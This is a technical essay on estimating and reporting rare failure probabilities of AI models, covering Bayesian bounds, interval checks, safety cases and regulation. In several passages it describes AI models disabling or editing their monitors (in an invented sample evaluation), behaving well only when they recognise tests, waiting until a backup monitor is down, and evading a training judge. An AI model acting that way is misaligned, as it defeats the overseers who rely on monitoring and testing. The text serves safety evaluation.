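Conservative Bayesian inference works directly with $p$, without a kernel, and assumes the worst prior that fits a few stated beliefs. For example, an evaluator might state only that they are 90% sure $p$ is at most 1 in 100,000. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) argues that a complete prior adds assumptions that could be dangerous, because conclusions from few or no failures are very sensitive to them.

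Suppose the evaluator holds that one belief, sees 1,000 clean random tests and wants to claim that $p$ is at most 1 in 10,000. The worst prior makes clean tests as improbable as possible if the claim is true and as probable as possible if it is false. It therefore puts the whole 90% at $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ and the other 10% just above $b = 10^{-4}$. Bayes' rule gives a posterior confidence of

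$$\frac{0.9\,(1-\varepsilon)^n}{0.9\,(1-\varepsilon)^n + 0.1\,(1-b)^n} = \frac{0.891}{0.891+0.090} \approx 90.8\% .$$

The tests have raised the confidence by less than one percentage point. Reaching 95% would take about 8,300 clean tests, which would cost $415,000 at $50 each. The rule of three requires 30,000 tests for the same limit, so the stated belief does save tests if it is well founded.

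The worst prior depends on the question. For each question, the table shows where that prior puts the remaining 10% of its probability, given the same belief and the same 1,000 tests.

| Quantity | Where the remaining 10% goes | Worst-case answer |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that $p$ is at most 1 in 10,000 | Just above 1 in 10,000 | 90.8% |
| Posterior mean of $p$ | About 1 in 960 | 4.9 in 100,000 |
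| Chance that the next 1,000 runs are clean | About 1 in 1,370 | 96.4% |

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that using the worst prior for one quantity to calculate another always errs towards optimism. Here, the prior from the first row would give a posterior mean of 1.8 in 100,000, which is 2.7 times too low. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) derives the worst case over collections of priors and test records for predictions like the one in the last row.

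These answers don't depend on how failures are arranged, so a narrow trigger causes no special difficulty as long as the tests are random draws. The drawback is that the evaluator gains nothing from choosing tests cleverly.

The main objection is that the worst prior can be too pessimistic to use. Suppose the evaluator wants to claim that $p$ is at most 1 in 100,000, the figure in the stated belief. The worst prior then puts the 10% just above that figure, where clean tests are practically as likely as just below it. The confidence stays at 90% even after a billion clean tests, and no sensible person would hold that prior. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) also notes that earlier work with this method found cases where road testing could not feasibly show the desired reliability.

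Adding beliefs makes the answers less pessimistic, but the answers then depend mostly on those beliefs. With the original belief, the worst-case chance that the next million runs are all clean is about 0.004%, because the prior puts no weight on failure rates below 1 in 100,000. If the evaluator is also 50% sure that failure is impossible, that chance rises to about 50%, and the 1,000 tests barely affect it.

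More clean runs are a better remedy when the evaluator can get them safely. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer starts with a limited release and expands it as failure-free use accumulates. In the example, about 26,600 clean runs would make the evaluator 99% confident that $p$ is at most 1 in 10,000. Runs from a limited release count towards that total only if they resemble the intended use and someone would have noticed a failure.

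## How to report the uncertainty

A 95% interval usually accounts only for the error from running a limited number of tests. For example, an estimate of $10^{-5}$ may have a narrow interval, from $5\times10^{-6}$ to $2\times10^{-5}$, but the true value can lie far outside it if the kernel is wrong, the judge is inaccurate or users' requests change.

### What a reader needs to know

An evaluator should state which probability they estimated separately from how they estimated it. Eshra and colleagues fix the prompt distribution and the definition of failure before choosing an algorithm, so another team could estimate the same probability by a different method and compare the results.

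The definition has to include the model's settings. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed on 8.7 in 1,000 fruit-harvest problems when Kim and colleagues took majority votes over 4 answers, and on 0.95 in 1,000, about a ninth as many, when they took votes over 16. A report that named only the model and the problems would fit either figure.

The reported number of tests should include the runs used for tuning. Kim and colleagues count the runs used to learn where to sample, but they count each vote as one inference, regardless of how many answers it uses. With 16 answers per vote, 5,000 votes would count as 5,000 inferences but require 80,000 runs of the model. Discarding estimates can also bias the reported result. If an evaluator tries five unbiased methods, each with an independent relative error of 39%, and publishes only the lowest result, that result will typically be about 40% too low.

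Readers also need the raw number of observed failures. An estimate of $10^{-5}$ may rest on 40 observed failures, or on a surrogate's predictions when no failures were observed. The surrogate-based estimate depends far more on the prior.

### What the printed interval leaves out

The examples in this table come from cases in the earlier sections.

| Source of uncertainty | Usually in the interval? | How large it can be |
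|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Yes | 39% for subset simulation at $10^{-5}$ with 4,600 tests |
| Surrogate | Only if its prior is right | A factor of 500 between two prior means |
| Judge | No | A factor of 100 with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 |
| Input distribution | No | A factor of 59 between two prompt generators |
| Change after testing | No | In ChatGPT traffic, typically more from week to week than between successive models |

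If the errors are independent and multiply the estimate, their variances add on a logarithmic scale. Suppose the sampling error is 39%, the judge could be off by a factor of 2 and the input distribution by a factor of 3, each at one standard deviation. The sampling error alone gives a 95% interval that extends a factor of 2.1 either side of the estimate. With all three errors, that factor is 14. Running four times as many tests would halve the sampling error but only reduce the combined factor from 14 to 13.

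Some of the omitted errors can be bounded. If no input is more than five times as common in use as in the tests, the failure probability in use is at most five times the one under the test distribution. A limit of 0.003 from 1,000 clean tests then becomes 0.015. Bishop and Povyakalo treat this mismatch in more detail in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, Salako and Zhao (2022) derive limits that allow for doubt about whether the clean tests were independent.

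### Intervals for very small numbers

The familiar "estimate plus or minus two standard errors" works badly when only a few tests fail. Take three failures in 300,000 direct samples, an estimate of $10^{-5}$ with a relative error $\delta$ of 58%. The usual 95% interval runs from $-1.3\times10^{-6}$ to $2.1\times10^{-5}$, and its lower end is impossible. On a logarithmic scale, the evaluator multiplies and divides instead:

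$$\hat p\,e^{-1.96\,\delta} \quad\text{to}\quad \hat p\,e^{1.96\,\delta}.$$

This gives $3.2\times10^{-6}$ to $3.1\times10^{-5}$, much closer to the exact binomial interval of $2.1\times10^{-6}$ to $2.9\times10^{-5}$. The exact interval is still better for direct sampling, but the logarithmic one is useful for methods that have no exact interval, such as subset simulation.

Papers often call $\delta$ the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by its mean. An evaluator can calculate it from a formula within one run or from the spread of several independent runs. Using the spread is safer because the formula may leave out correlations between samples. With only five runs, however, the calculated $\delta$ is itself uncertain by about 35%.

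For weighted samples, the report should add the effective sample size of the failures,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of failure $i$. Suppose a method finds 40 failures, of which 39 have a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 100. The effective number is 1.9, so the relative error is about 72%, not the 16% that 40 equal failures would give.

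These formulas, like the usual error bars, don't work when no test produces a failure. Kim and colleagues sensibly report an exact upper limit instead wherever they saw no failures. An estimate of zero from importance sampling or splitting also needs an upper limit reported with it, calculated from ordinary draws from the input distribution.

### Checking that intervals contain the truth

Kim and colleagues checked how often their 99% intervals contained the true value. For each sample size, they drew 100 independent sets of samples, calculated an interval from each, and counted how many contained a reference value based on a billion draws. They reported savings only for settings where at least 98 of the 100 intervals contained the reference value.

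This is better than what most evaluations do, but the check is fairly weak. An interval that contained the truth only 97% of the time would pass 42% of the time. The researchers then picked the most efficient settings among those that passed, which favours lucky ones. The reference value also came from the same stored answers as the samples, so the check can reveal a mistake in the statistics but not in the judge or the choice of problems.

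Checking coverage requires knowing the true probability, which nobody does for a failure with a probability of $10^{-7}$. An evaluator can instead run the check on a milder and more common failure. Parulekar and Liu did something similar when tuning their splitting method, using events with probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$, which direct sampling can measure. Good coverage on the common failure is encouraging but doesn't guarantee good coverage on the rarer one, which may have a different cause.

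Agreement between repeated runs does not show that an estimate is accurate, because runs that use the same badly fitted distribution can all be wrong in the same direction. When Parulekar and Liu repeated their method on the same token, the results varied little compared with how much the method's error varied between tokens. Across the estimators they tested, the spread in error between tokens was 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten.

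### Why the median misleads

Suppose the posterior for $p$ is lognormal, meaning that $\ln p$ is normally distributed, with a median of $10^{-6}$ and a standard deviation of one factor of ten. The true value is as likely to be above one in a million as below it, so $10^{-6}$ looks like a natural best estimate. The mean is 14 times higher:

$$10^{-6}\times e^{(\ln 10)^2/2} \approx 1.4\times10^{-5}.$$

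The mean is the relevant number for predicting failures. If $g(p)$ is the density of an evaluator's beliefs about $p$, the chance that the next randomly chosen run fails is $\int p\,g(p)\,dp$, the mean of those beliefs (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011, *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*). In this example, the evaluator should expect 14 failures in a million runs instead of one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applies its safety goals to the mean of the probability distribution, and NRC (1999) describes this practice as an implicit way of taking uncertainty into account.

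The drawback is that the mean depends on the least certain part of the posterior. Values of $p$ above 1 in 10,000 have only a 2.3% probability but contribute 62% of the mean. If the standard deviation were 1.5 factors of ten, the mean would be 390 times the median. A report should therefore give the mean, the median and the 95% interval, which here runs from $1.1\times10^{-8}$ to $9.1\times10^{-5}$.

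The mean can also mislead readers who treat it as the known value of $p$. They would conclude that at least one failure in a million runs is almost certain. Averaging the chance over the whole posterior gives about 58%, because the posterior puts substantial weight on values of $p$ too low to make a failure likely.

### Doubt about the method itself

A posterior takes the method that produced it for granted. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the improbable*, argue that when an estimated probability is very small, the chance of a flaw in the argument behind it can matter more than the estimate. If $F$ is the failure and $A$ means that the argument is sound, then

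$$P(F) = P(F\mid A)\,P(A) + P(F\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

A calculation supplies only $P(F\mid A)$. Suppose an evaluator is 95% confident in a method that gives $10^{-7}$, and thinks the failure probability would be $10^{-3}$ if the method were wrong. The overall probability is

$$0.95\times10^{-7} + 0.05\times10^{-3} \approx 5\times10^{-5},$$

which is 500 times the method's answer. Improving the method's answer from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-9}$ would make almost no difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same point about a physicist who put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below $10^{-40}$.

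Ord and colleagues separate flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation. For a surrogate-based estimate, the theory might be that similar prompts produce similar behaviour, the model would include the kernel, and the calculation would be the code. Parulekar and Liu found a code error in the public version of Wu and Hilton's activation-recombination method. The error made it treat some valid cases as violations, and fixing it improved the method's results.

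Ord and colleagues agree that extra uncertainty can generally lower a probability as easily as raise it, but when the estimate is already close to zero, nearly every alternative is higher. Even then, correcting a flaw can lower the estimate, as their main example shows. A safety analysis for an earlier collider put one risk below $2\times10^{-9}$ a year. Five years after the collider started, two researchers pointed out a gap in the reasoning, and their corrected upper limit was lower, at $10^{-12}$.

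Ord and colleagues argue that a second, independent argument can shrink the doubt about an estimate, in reply to the objection that doubt never disappears completely. Random tests can serve as that second argument. In the example above, 5,000 random tests without a failure, none of them used in the original estimate, would reduce the overall probability from $5\times10^{-5}$ to about $4.5\times10^{-7}$, because a failure rate of $10^{-3}$ would very probably have shown up. If the evaluator's fallback figure were $10^{-4}$ instead, the same tests would reduce the overall probability only from $5.1\times10^{-6}$ to $3.2\times10^{-6}$.

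Critics also say the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. A related worry is that large enough stakes would make any tiny probability decisive. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, but this doesn't help an evaluator whose own estimate is $10^{-7}$.

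The argument also applies to itself, as the paper acknowledges. In the paper's example, the argument raises a risk estimate from $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-6}$, but there is a 90% chance that the argument is wrong and the original figure should stand. The combined probability is still about $10^{-7}$, a hundred times the original.

A more serious difficulty is that the overall probability depends mostly on the fallback figure, which is a guess. Changing that figure from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-5}$, when there may be little evidence for either, reduces the overall probability from $5\times10^{-5}$ to $6\times10^{-7}$. The evaluator should report the estimate, the degree of doubt and the fallback figure separately, so that readers can substitute their own.

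If the evaluator can't defend any fallback figure, Bishop and colleagues give the worst case. With doubt $d$ that $p$ is at most $b$, the most pessimistic belief puts $1-d$ at $b$ and $d$ at 1, so the chance of failure on the next run is at most

$$b + d - bd.$$

One informal habit is to be 99% confident that $p$ is below $10^{-5}$ and then treat it as certain that $p$ is below $10^{-3}$. The formula gives a worst case of about $10^{-2}$, ten times higher. Even a few clean tests lower the worst case a great deal, because they rule out values of $p$ near 1. For an evaluator who is 99% sure that $p$ is below 5 in 10,000, it falls from 105 in 10,000 to 5.7 in 10,000 after 50 clean runs.

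### Scoring estimates when the truth is known

A benchmark with known probabilities can show which estimator to trust, but the result depends on how the benchmark scores errors. Parulekar and Liu's loss is

$$L(p,\hat p) = \int_p^{\hat p} (t-p)\,(t+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}\,dt .$$

This adds up the distance from the true value $p$ at every point between it and the estimate $\hat p$, giving more weight to points near zero. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how much more, and the small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite at zero. To make a tenfold error count about equally at $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, they multiply each loss by $p^{\alpha-2}$. Ignoring $\varepsilon$, the penalties for tenfold errors are:

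| $\alpha$ | Ten times too low | Ten times too high | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.96 | 2.96 | 1 |
| 2 | 6.70 | 1.40 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 40.5 | 0.405 | 100 |

With $\alpha=2$ and $\varepsilon=0$, this is Wu and Hilton's loss. Parulekar and Liu suggest 1.5 for comparing methods neutrally and 3 to 6 for a "catastrophic-risk audit", with extra weight on the rarest events.

The choice of $\alpha$ can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose one method's estimates are always ten times too high, and another's are exactly right half the time and ten times too low the other half. With $\alpha=1.5$, their average losses are 2.96 and 1.48, so the second method is better. With $\alpha=2$, the losses are 1.40 and 3.35, so the first is better. The ranking also changed on the real benchmark. With $\alpha=1.5$, Parulekar and Liu's splitting method beat activation recombination on the one-layer and four-layer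 models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model, but with $\alpha=2$, recombination won.

The loss for an estimate of zero depends on $\varepsilon$. For a true probability of $10^{-9}$ and $\alpha=2$, it is about 3,000 with the researchers' $\varepsilon$ of $3.3\times10^{-13}$ and about 1,000 with $10^{-12}$. They report that the rankings stayed the same when they varied $\varepsilon$ over four powers of ten. The reference values have a relative error of about 48% at a probability of $10^{-9}$.

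Without the factor $p^{\alpha-2}$, an evaluator who is unsure of $p$ minimises the expected loss by reporting the posterior mean, whatever the value of $\alpha$. With the factor, the best report depends on $\alpha$. For the lognormal posterior with a median of $10^{-6}$, it is the median at $\alpha=1.5$, the mean at $\alpha=2$ and about 0.003 at $\alpha=3$. Parulekar and Liu say that the factor creates no incentive to misreport because the true value always scores best, but this argument assumes that the evaluator knows $p$. The weighted loss is useful for comparing methods, but an evaluator shouldn't choose the number to publish by minimising it.

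### A sample report

The following evaluation is invented. It concerns a coding agent that might interfere with the software monitoring it.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure | The agent disables or edits a monitoring process during a task without being asked to |
| Model and settings | Agent version 3.2, high reasoning effort, temperature 1, shell and file tools, no internet access |
| Input distribution | 200,000 internal coding tasks from October 2026. In 2,000 of them (1%), the agent could reach the monitoring settings |
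| Tests | 3,000 runs at 50 dollars each: 200 for tuning, 800 on tasks with the settings in reach, 2,000 on other tasks. Each task ran once |
| Judge | The automated judge flagged 31 runs, and two reviewers confirmed 8. The judge caught 45 of 50 planted failures |
| Failures | 8 in 800 with the settings in reach, 0 in 2,000 on other tasks |
| Estimator | Failure rate in each group, weighted by the group's share of tasks |
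| Estimate of $p$ | 1.0 in 10,000 |
| 95% interval for the first group's contribution | 0.43 to 2.0 in 10,000 |
| 95% upper limit on $p$ | 20 in 10,000 |
| Posterior mean of $p$ | 6.1 in 10,000 with a uniform prior for each group, 3.5 in 10,000 with a Jeffreys prior |
| Variation between runs | 1, 3, 2 and 2 failures in four independent batches of 200 tasks from the first group |
| Not in the interval | Failures missed by the judge would raise the figures by about 11%, or 28% at the lower confidence limit for its sensitivity. The first group's share of tasks ranged from 0.6% to 1.7% by week. Later versions are untested |
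| Doubt about the method | 5% that the agent recognised the tests, with $p$ at 1 in 100 if so. This raises the mean from 6.1 to 11 in 10,000 |

The upper limit is 20 times the estimate because of the tasks on which nothing went wrong. These tasks make up 99% of the agent's work, and after 2,000 runs without a failure, their failure rate could still be as high as 18 in 10,000.

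## What these estimates can support in a safety case

A developer who wants to release a model needs an argument that leads from test results to a decision. Safety-critical industries call this a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety frameworks, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have published sketches of safety cases for frontier models.

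### Claims, arguments and evidence

The claim in a safety case states what is safe and for what use. The evidence includes test results and design records, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published framework for placing evidence directly under the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two.

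That gap is easy to create with a failure probability. "The agent passed 1,000 random tests" is evidence, and "the agent will fail on fewer than 3 in 1,000 tasks" is a claim about the future. To get from one to the other, the developer has to defend four more claims:

- The test inputs occur in about the same proportions as the inputs in use.
- The judge detects the failures that matter, and someone has measured how many it misses.
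- The model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.
- The model, its tools and its users don't change after testing.

Suppose an evaluator is 95% confident in the statistical limit and 95% confident in each of these four claims. The five 5% doubts could add up to 25%, so the overall confidence might be as low as 75%. To guarantee 95% overall without knowing how the doubts are related, the evaluator would need 99% confidence in each. Running more tests helps only with the statistical limit.

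The claim about change goes out of date soonest, since misbehaviour rates in ChatGPT traffic shifted even from week to week. Feakins and colleagues describe a safety case as a document that engineers maintain from the start of development until the system is retired. A language model's safety case should at least list the changes that would invalidate it, such as a new tool or a new group of users.

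*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes direct claims of safety from claims that safety holds only under stated constraints. A failure probability can support only a constrained claim, because its value depends on the input distribution. The probability also describes only the model, whereas *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Paterson, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) builds the case around the whole system in its setting. Whether a failure does any harm depends on the permissions, monitors and people around the model.

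Feakins and colleagues would consider even a very low failure probability insufficient evidence of safety on its own. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". This is a fair warning, but developers don't design a language model's behaviour part by part, as engineers design an engine. They therefore have less design evidence to offer and have to rely more on testing than aircraft makers do.

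### Five claims in order of strength

The table lists five claims, starting with the one that assumes least about the world outside the tests. The first two rows give the number of runs needed for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The next two rows assume that no run fails.

| Claim | Example | Direct runs needed | Cost at 50 dollars a run |
|---|---|---|---|
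| One version fails less often than another | 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 | About 47,000 per version | 4.7 million dollars |
| A fix lowered the failure rate | From 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | About 11,000 before and after | 1.1 million dollars |
| A common failure stays below a limit | Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 15,000 dollars |
| A rare failure stays below a limit | Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 15 million dollars |
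| Catastrophe cannot happen | Zero | No number is enough | – |

Comparing two versions takes many prompts because both have to fail often enough to be counted. Giving both the same prompts can reduce the number needed. If every prompt that makes the new version fail also makes the old one fail, 16,000 prompts are enough instead of 47,000.

The advantage of a comparison is that some errors cancel. If the judge has sensitivity $s$ and false-alarm rate $\varepsilon$ on both versions, the difference between the flagged rates is

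$$q_{\text{old}} - q_{\text{new}} = (s-\varepsilon)\,(p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}}),$$

so false alarms can't make the worse version look better, apart from chance, although they can still hide how large the improvement is in proportion.

Comparing two versions of a model doesn't cancel the effect of test recognition if one version recognises tests more often. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as its predecessor on simulated coding tasks. A model no safer than its predecessor would show the same drop if it recognised half of the tests and behaved well on those, while its predecessor recognised none. OpenAI worked to make its simulations hard to recognise, which makes this explanation less likely, but a comparison still needs evidence that both versions recognise tests about equally often.

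A developer who claims that a fix worked has to measure the new failure rate on fresh prompts. Suppose 10,000 prompts each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of failure, and ten of them fail. If the developer changes nothing and reruns those ten, there is a 99% chance that all ten pass. If failures instead fall from 20 in 20,000 to 5 in 20,000 on fresh prompts, that would be quite strong evidence of a lower failure rate. A drop at least that large would occur only about 0.2% of the time if the fix had no effect, and the new rate is probably between 7% and 69% of the old one. The evaluator should also use a judge that wasn't used to train the fix, since the model may have learned to avoid being flagged by the training judge without behaving better.

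Ordinary testing supports a limit on how often a common failure happens well, without a kernel or a severity score. Simple multiplication can often account for the remaining doubts. If the judge catches 80% of failures, and no input is more than twice as common in use as in the tests, a limit of 1% rises to 2.5%. That may still be low enough for a failure that wastes a user's time.

To estimate the probability of a rare failure, the developer has to either do several hundred thousand runs or accept an assumption, such as that a surrogate's kernel is suitable or that near misses lead towards failure. Each assumption becomes another claim in the safety case that needs its own evidence, which the tests used for the estimate usually can't provide.

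Sometimes the design of the system can. In the coding-agent example, one task in 10,000 lets the agent change its own permissions. Suppose the access controls really do make this impossible on every other task. The evaluator can then spend all 1,000 tests on permissions tasks. If none fails, the agent's failure rate on those tasks is below 0.003, and the probability of a permissions failure on a random task is below

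$$10^{-4} \times 0.003 = 3\times10^{-7}.$$

Direct sampling would need about ten million runs without a failure to reach the same limit. This estimate needs fewer because we know where failures can't occur, which an engineer can check by examining the access controls. The limit covers only this kind of failure.

No amount of sampling can rule out catastrophe, because the tests can always miss a sufficiently narrow trigger. To rule it out, a developer needs a reason why the failure is impossible, for example that the model lacks the necessary skill, that it has no connection to the equipment it would need, or that someone has proved a property of the system that prevents the failure. These reasons can also be wrong, so a safety case can rule out catastrophe only under stated assumptions.

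### When users or models choose the moment

All the estimates so far average over inputs whose likelihood doesn't depend on whether they cause a failure. This is reasonable for weather and for most user requests, but wrong for inputs from someone who is looking for failures.

If each new wording of a harmful request has a 1-in-10,000 chance of working, a user who writes a program to try 50,000 wordings has a 99.3% chance of at least one success, and can then reuse and share the wording that worked. If an input that made up one in a billion messages during testing becomes one in a thousand after someone posts it online, it is a million times as common. Even a limit of $3\times10^{-7}$, multiplied by a million, becomes 30%. With no restriction on the inputs, the failure probability can rise as far as the highest $f(x)$ that anyone can find, and the average contains almost no information about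 that maximum.

A model that waits for an opportunity causes a different problem. Consider an agent that tries to disable its monitor on 1 in 100,000 tasks, with a backup monitor that is down 0.1% of the time. If the two events are independent, the agent gets away with it on one task in 100 million. But the correct formula is

$$P(\text{attempt and backup down}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{backup down} \mid \text{attempt}),$$

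and an agent that acts only when the backup is down makes the last term 1. The probability is then one in 100,000, a thousand times higher, although the average rate of attempts hasn't changed. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, list this as a basic difference from physical systems. A pump doesn't look for the moment when its backup valve is stuck, but an AI system may find and exploit weaknesses that its designers never considered.

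The evaluator can treat attacks as a separate input distribution, with a red team as the process that generates the inputs, as the Alignment Research Center suggests. If 200 independent teams each spend a day trying to break the model and none succeeds, the 95% upper limit is 1.5% per team-day. Combining this limit with an estimate of how many people will attack the model gives a failure probability that includes deliberate misuse. For models that wait for an opportunity to misbehave, the evaluator can build tasks in which the supervision appears to have failed.

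I think this reply works for a claim about limited effort, such as "a skilled team with one day and no access to the weights succeeds less than 1.5% of the time".

The estimate gives much weaker support to a claim about all attackers. If they spend 10,000 team-days on the model in a year, an upper limit of 1.5% per team-day allows 150 successes, and one may be enough once the method is public. Attackers also change their methods when a developer blocks the current ones, so the tested distribution describes attacks that are already out of date. The staged opportunities are weak evidence for a different reason, which is that a model looking for gaps in supervision has good reason to check whether a gap is real.

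### How other sectors use numerical targets

Several industries do set numerical limits on rare disasters:

| Sector | Target |
|---|---|
| Ordinary US buildings (ASCE 7) | About 3 structural failures per 100,000 buildings a year, for failures that are neither sudden nor widespread |
| US highway bridges (AASHTO) | A reliability index of 3.5, or about 2.3 failures per 10,000 bridges over a 75-year life |
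| Large US passenger aircraft (AC 25.1309) | Less than one in a billion per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition |
| US nuclear plants (safety goals) | Added risk of early death for nearby residents of at most 0.1% of their risk from other accidents |

Engineers estimate failure rates as low as one in a billion hours by combining measurements of an aircraft's parts, since nobody tests a whole aircraft for that long. If a plane has three independent hydraulic systems and each fails once in 1,000 hours, all three fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Each system's rate is easy to measure, and airlines have long records of how often such parts fail. But the calculation is only right if the systems fail independently. If a single event, such as debris from an engine, disables all three once in a million hours, the true rate is about a thousand times higher than the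 calculated one.

Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a neural network can't be divided into parts like this. Engineers can represent a power grid as generators, lines and transformers, measure each one and combine the results. Nobody knows how to divide a model's weights in the same way. A second model added as a monitor is a separate component, but two models trained on similar data may well fail on the same inputs, like the three hydraulic systems hit by the same debris.

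Engineers can also add a margin and calculate how much it reduces the probability of failure. For the beam in the earlier example, increasing the average strength by 10% without changing the spread raises the reliability index from 4 to 4.8 and makes failure about 40 times less likely. No comparable formula gives the amount of additional safety training that would make a model 40 times less likely to disable its monitor.

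Understanding the physics also helps engineers find mistakes before a disaster. In 1978, after New York's Citicorp Center had opened, its structural engineer discovered that certain winds put far more stress on the tower's joints than the design allowed for. He calculated that a storm strong enough to topple the tower if its damping system lost power had about a 1-in-16 chance of arriving in any year. Workers then welded plates over the joints. The engineer could find the error by checking the calculation, without waiting for a collapse.

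*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain events. Aviation rules, for example, require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. The aviation software standard, DO-178C, sets stricter development procedures for more critical code without assigning it a failure rate. Software is the part of an aircraft that most resembles a language model, so aviation's one-in-a-billion figure is a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears.

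### Should AI have numerical targets?

Touzet and colleagues favour a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the work, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. One advantage is that society, rather than each company, would decide how much risk to accept. Current frameworks mostly measure what a model can do. Touzet and colleagues object that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate and doesn't show how likely or how severe harm would be. They want risk estimates to feed into safety cases, not to be replaced by them.

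Wisakanto and colleagues also want numbers, but in broad bands, such as factors of ten, because there is too little history for precise values. This is sensible, although the bands may have to be very broad. In the sample report on a coding agent, the figures for a failure that testers had observed eight times still ranged from 0.43 to 20 failures in 10,000 tasks, which covers parts of three bands.

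The main argument against targets is that a regulator couldn't tell whether a developer had met one. If the limit for a catastrophe is $10^{-7}$, no affordable set of tests could disprove a developer's estimate of $10^{-8}$. When tests find no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, so a company under commercial pressure could easily choose a favourable method. Feakins and colleagues warn about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They also object to turning safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because safety cases developed under regulators who set goals and let each developer argue how to meet them. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher they cite, worries that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence.

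Whether regulators should set a numerical limit on the probability of a failure probably depends on how rare the failure is. A limit of 1 in 1,000 is practical, because an outside evaluator can check it with about 3,000 runs without a failure, and a developer who misses it will be found out. For catastrophes, a target could still be useful to state what risk society will accept, and a developer who couldn't show that its model met the target would have to restrict or delay the model. But regulators would need to judge the assumptions behind a developer's estimate, because a rule that accepted any low enough estimate would reward the developers with the most optimistic assumptions.

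### What current rules and commitments require

The European Union comes closest to requiring risk estimates. Its AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet them. Under the code's safety chapter, companies that sign agree to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk they identify. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, they are supposed to base these estimates on model evaluations, scenarios of how harm could occur, and monitoring after release.

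The code accepts qualitative estimates of both, so a company can write "unlikely" instead of a probability such as $10^{-5}$. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the requirement a major advance on current practice, but slightly overstates it by saying that companies must quantify both. The code does require the kind of reasoning used in nuclear and aviation safety, but companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk, which must include a safety margin for uncertainty.

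The code also requires outside evaluation, with two exceptions described in the encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company can skip it if the model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, or if the company can't find a qualified evaluator. Similar safety is judged partly by benchmark performance, which is risky for rare failures because two models with the same benchmark scores can behave very differently on one input in 100,000.

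The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks that include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

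The United States relies on a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on frontier models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Each company promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent committee of its board. The controls are meant to cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.

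None of this requires a failure probability. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the outside auditor's job is to assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". A monitor can operate as intended and still miss four failures out of five. An auditor could confirm that it was switched on, that staff read its alerts and that the company fixed the problems it found, without anyone having measured what share of failures it misses.

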